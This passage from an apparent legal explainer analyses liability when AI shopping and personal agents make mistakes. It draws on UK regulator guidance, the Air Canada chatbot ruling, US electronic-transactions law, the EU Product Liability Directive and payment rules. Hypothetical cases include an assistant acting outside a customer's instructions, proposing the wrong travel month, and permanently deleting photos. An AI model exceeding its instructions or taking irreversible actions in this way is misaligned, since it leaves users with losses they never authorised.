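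The CMA regards confirmations as useful, but its guidance does not treat them as a transfer of responsibility. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a CMA research paper published the same day, describes a hypothetical agent that manages a person's shopping and household bills. Two of its six suggested safeguards are "mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions" and clear accountability, including liability if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions. If a confirmation were enough to protect the business, much of the second safeguard would be redundant. The paper also warns that people who delegate a great deal may defer too readily and lose the ability to spot errors, so it does not assume that every confirmation is informed.

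The best-known ruling, from Canada, reached a similar result. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. He bought the tickets, and the airline refused his claim because its policy did not allow reductions after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

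Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The tribunal also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the linked page, because he had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another. He received about C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt had chosen and approved the purchase himself, but he relied on wrong information from the airline, so his approval did not protect it from liability. The tribunal's reasoning seems sound, but this was a small-claims decision and does not bind other courts.

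### When the consumer brings the agent

An airline does not choose the assistant that shops on a traveller's behalf, cannot test it and may not know it is there. CMS's *AI shopping agents* describes how UK consumer law applies to such agents as "uncertain and untested". Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* raises the question of whether an AI agent is an "agent" in the legal sense, since it has no legal personality. Software can't owe the traveller compensation for exceeding its instructions, as a human agent can, so any claim has to be against the company behind it.

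That company does have duties to the traveller, because she is its customer even if she wanted the airline's ticket. One of the CMA's examples is a comparison service whose agent asks customers for their preferences and then recommends deals. The results should match the customer's criteria, and a May flight does not match the traveller's. The service should also disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. These disclosures would cover some of the choices behind the six fares that the traveller never saw, but they would not by themselves let her change how the fares are ranked.

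UK law also requires a business that contracts to provide a consumer service to use reasonable care and skill, and the business cannot exclude that duty in its terms. Proposing May dates for a March conference looks like a breach. The company could argue that the traveller had a clear chance to catch the error, and a court might then reduce what she recovers. If the assistant is free, the company might also argue that there was no contract for a service. No court appears to have ruled on either argument for a purchase like this one.

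It can be hard to say whether a shopping agent acts for the customer or for the retailer that owns it. With Amazon's "Buy For Me", for example, an agent sends a customer's payment and delivery details to another merchant while the customer stays on Amazon's site. The Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, describes this product in *From Chatbot to Checkout* and adds that a provider may break consumer protection or competition law if it charges merchants for a place in the agent's results or favours its own goods.

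On 30 October 2026, the UK's CMA, Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), ICO and communications regulator Ofcom issued a joint statement on personal AI agents through their common body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The statement explains how existing law applies to these agents and how the four regulators will cooperate as more people use them, according to the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). It creates no new duties. In a joint letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) also set out what it expects of firms that bring personal agents to market.

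An earlier DRCF paper, from March 2026, shows why regulators need to cooperate. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, an agent that acts across several platforms can come under data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law at once, which exposes gaps in sector-by-sector regulation. If an assistant books the wrong flight, the traveller may still not know whom to sue, even if several regulators take an interest in the product.

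Newer rulings settle only narrow points. In a case reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China rejected a claim by a man who had used a chatbot that gave him wrong information about a university and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The court held that a chatbot cannot make a binding promise by itself and that the chatbot's maker had not adopted this promise. Moffatt's case differed because Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's terms to one of the airline's customers.

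In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity, an AI search company, to keep its shopping agent out of password-protected parts of Amazon's site. Customers had given the agent permission to use their accounts, but Amazon had not. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. The dispute is about access rather than who pays for a bad purchase, but it illustrates that users can approve an action for themselves but not for the seller.

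### Undoing a contract made by mistake

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law, covers contracts made by software. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions. The drafters' comments describe an electronic agent as a tool, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for its results. The traveller is therefore probably bound by the purchase of the May flight, and probably would be even if she had not been asked to approve it.

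Section 10 gives individuals a way out of some mistakes. A person can avoid the effect of an error if all of these are true:

- She made the error while dealing with another party's electronic agent.
- That agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it.
- On learning of the error, she promptly tells the other party about it and says that she did not intend to be bound.
- She takes reasonable steps to return what she received, or destroys it if the other party tells her to.
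- She has not used it or benefited from it.

A contract cannot take this right away. Suppose the traveller books on the airline's website herself, picks May by accident, and the site takes her money immediately. She can cancel if she writes to the airline that evening. She would not have this right if the site had first shown her the date and asked her to confirm, because under the comments, a confirmation screen showing all the information counts as an opportunity to prevent the error.

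The section contains no test of whether such screens work, so one that 86 in 100 people click through would seem to protect the seller as well as one that everybody reads. The Future of Privacy Forum accordingly advises companies to use confirmation prompts and purchase limits to reduce the risk that customers will undo their orders. That is sound legal advice, but it gives a company no reason to measure how often its prompts catch errors. The screen does have to show what the buyer is agreeing to, so a prompt that omits a $35 fee should give the hotel much less protection.

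The law is less clear when the assistant makes the mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum interprets section 10 as letting users escape a purchase by an AI agent if they had no chance to correct an error. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) gives much the same interpretation. The text seems narrower. West Virginia's version, *Effect of change or error*, refers to "an error made by the individual", and the drafters' comments exclude errors made by the electronic agent. Those fall under the ordinary law of mistake, where the traveller would usually have to show that the airline caused the error or had reason to know of it, or that holding her to the ticket would be unconscionable. Selling a seat in May gives the airline no reason to suspect an error.

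One argument for the broader reading is that the drafters wrote for software that followed preset instructions and expected courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if programs learned to act autonomously. But ignoring the words "made by the individual" is a bigger step than adapting a definition, and a court might well decline to take it.

If the traveller can't undo the purchase, she may still have a claim against the assistant's maker, though the maker's terms will often put all responsibility on her. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a disclaimer this sweeping may be unenforceable under the doctrine of unconscionability, which lets courts refuse to apply grossly unfair terms. This gives her little protection in practice, because going to court would cost far more than her $310 ticket.

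The European Law Institute (ELI), an association of lawyers and academics that drafts model laws, adopted a more detailed proposal for rules on consumers' digital assistants on 15 April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). The rules have no legal force unless a legislature adopts them. Like UETA, they treat the assistant as the user's tool, not as an agent in its own right.

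At the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, one commentator doubted that this differs much from agency law in practice. She also worried that the rules could be unfair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably, and that some of the liability provisions could burden suppliers and discourage innovation. The rules therefore seem to move part of the risk away from consumers. That seems right for a $310 ticket, since an airline or a software company can spread the cost of rare errors over millions of sales.

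Rodriguez de las Heras (2025), one of the four academics who led the project, also lists ELI's wider principles for automated decisions, including that risks fall on the "operator". The operator of a hiring tool is clearly the employer, but the operator of a personal assistant could be either the company that runs the software or the traveller who switched it on, so either could bear the loss.

### Defective products

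None of this helps much with the deleted photos, where there was no seller and no contract to undo. The EU's new Product Liability Directive may help. It expressly counts software as a product and is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect.

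The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of a May flight or a $35 fee. It could cover harm from a missed dose of medicine or the loss of a folder of family photos. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so national law still governs claims over bad purchases.

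Suppose the owner of the photos lives in Lisbon. She would argue that an assistant that buries a permanent deletion among 300 prompts is not as safe as people are entitled to expect, especially when it could have moved the folder to the trash. The company would reply that it asked her. The directive lets courts reduce compensation when the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage, so she might receive less because she clicked "approve". But if users at that stage of a session catch only one dangerous action in twenty, it is hard to call her click much of a fault. A company that has measured this rate can expect the figure to come up in court.

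Two rules help the claimant. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company that kept no copy of the prompts might find it hard to show that they were clear. The claimant may still recover little money. The directive guarantees compensation for material losses, but family photos have almost no market value, and whether she recovers anything for their sentimental value depends on her country's law.

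### Unauthorised payments

Payment law often gives consumers their quickest remedy, because the bank or card company has to deal with the claim. But the remedy depends on whether the customer authorised the payment, and a claim over the May flight fails because the customer agreed to pay that airline that amount.

She has a better chance with the hotel charge, because US credit card law counts a charge in the wrong amount as a billing error, which lets her dispute the extra $35. If someone uses a credit card without any authority, US law limits the cardholder's liability to $50.

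US rules for debit cards and bank transfers are a poor fit for AI agents that exceed their instructions. The rules distinguish a thief from a person the customer has given her card to. If she lends it to a colleague to buy lunch and he buys a television, she bears the whole loss until she tells the bank that he no longer has permission. To the bank, a traveller who gives an AI assistant her card details and a $400 limit may look like the customer who lent her card. It is undecided whether software, or the company behind it, counts as such a "person". Signed purchase limits would help the traveller by showing the payment companies what she had allowed.

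Under UK law, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and a record that someone used her card or login is not necessarily enough to prove she consented. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. It can refuse if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent, and giving an AI assistant her banking password might count as gross negligence.

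The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA asks payment firms to consider whether to accept instructions from an AI agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. Financial firms remain responsible for complying with the rules when another company supplies the AI.

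### Who bears the loss

The table applies these rules to the three cases, assuming the traveller used her own assistant. It combines US, UK and EU law, so details will differ from place to place.

| Case | Who probably bears the loss | Why | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The May flight, after a clear prompt | The traveller, unless she cancels within the 24 hours that US rules usually allow | The airline sold what the assistant ordered, and she authorised the payment | Whether the assistant's maker must share the loss for proposing the wrong month, and whether its disclaimer would hold |
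| The hotel room with a hidden $35 fee | The business that hid the fee | She approved a lower amount, and US and UK rules require prices to include compulsory charges | Who pays if the hotel disclosed the fee and the assistant left it out, since a court might treat what the assistant "knew" as what she knew |
| The photos, deleted at prompt 212 of 300 | The user in most places, and possibly the assistant's maker in the EU | There is no purchase to cancel or payment to dispute, but the new EU rules cover destroyed personal data | Whether too many prompts can make a product defective, how far her click reduces the award, and what the photos are worth |
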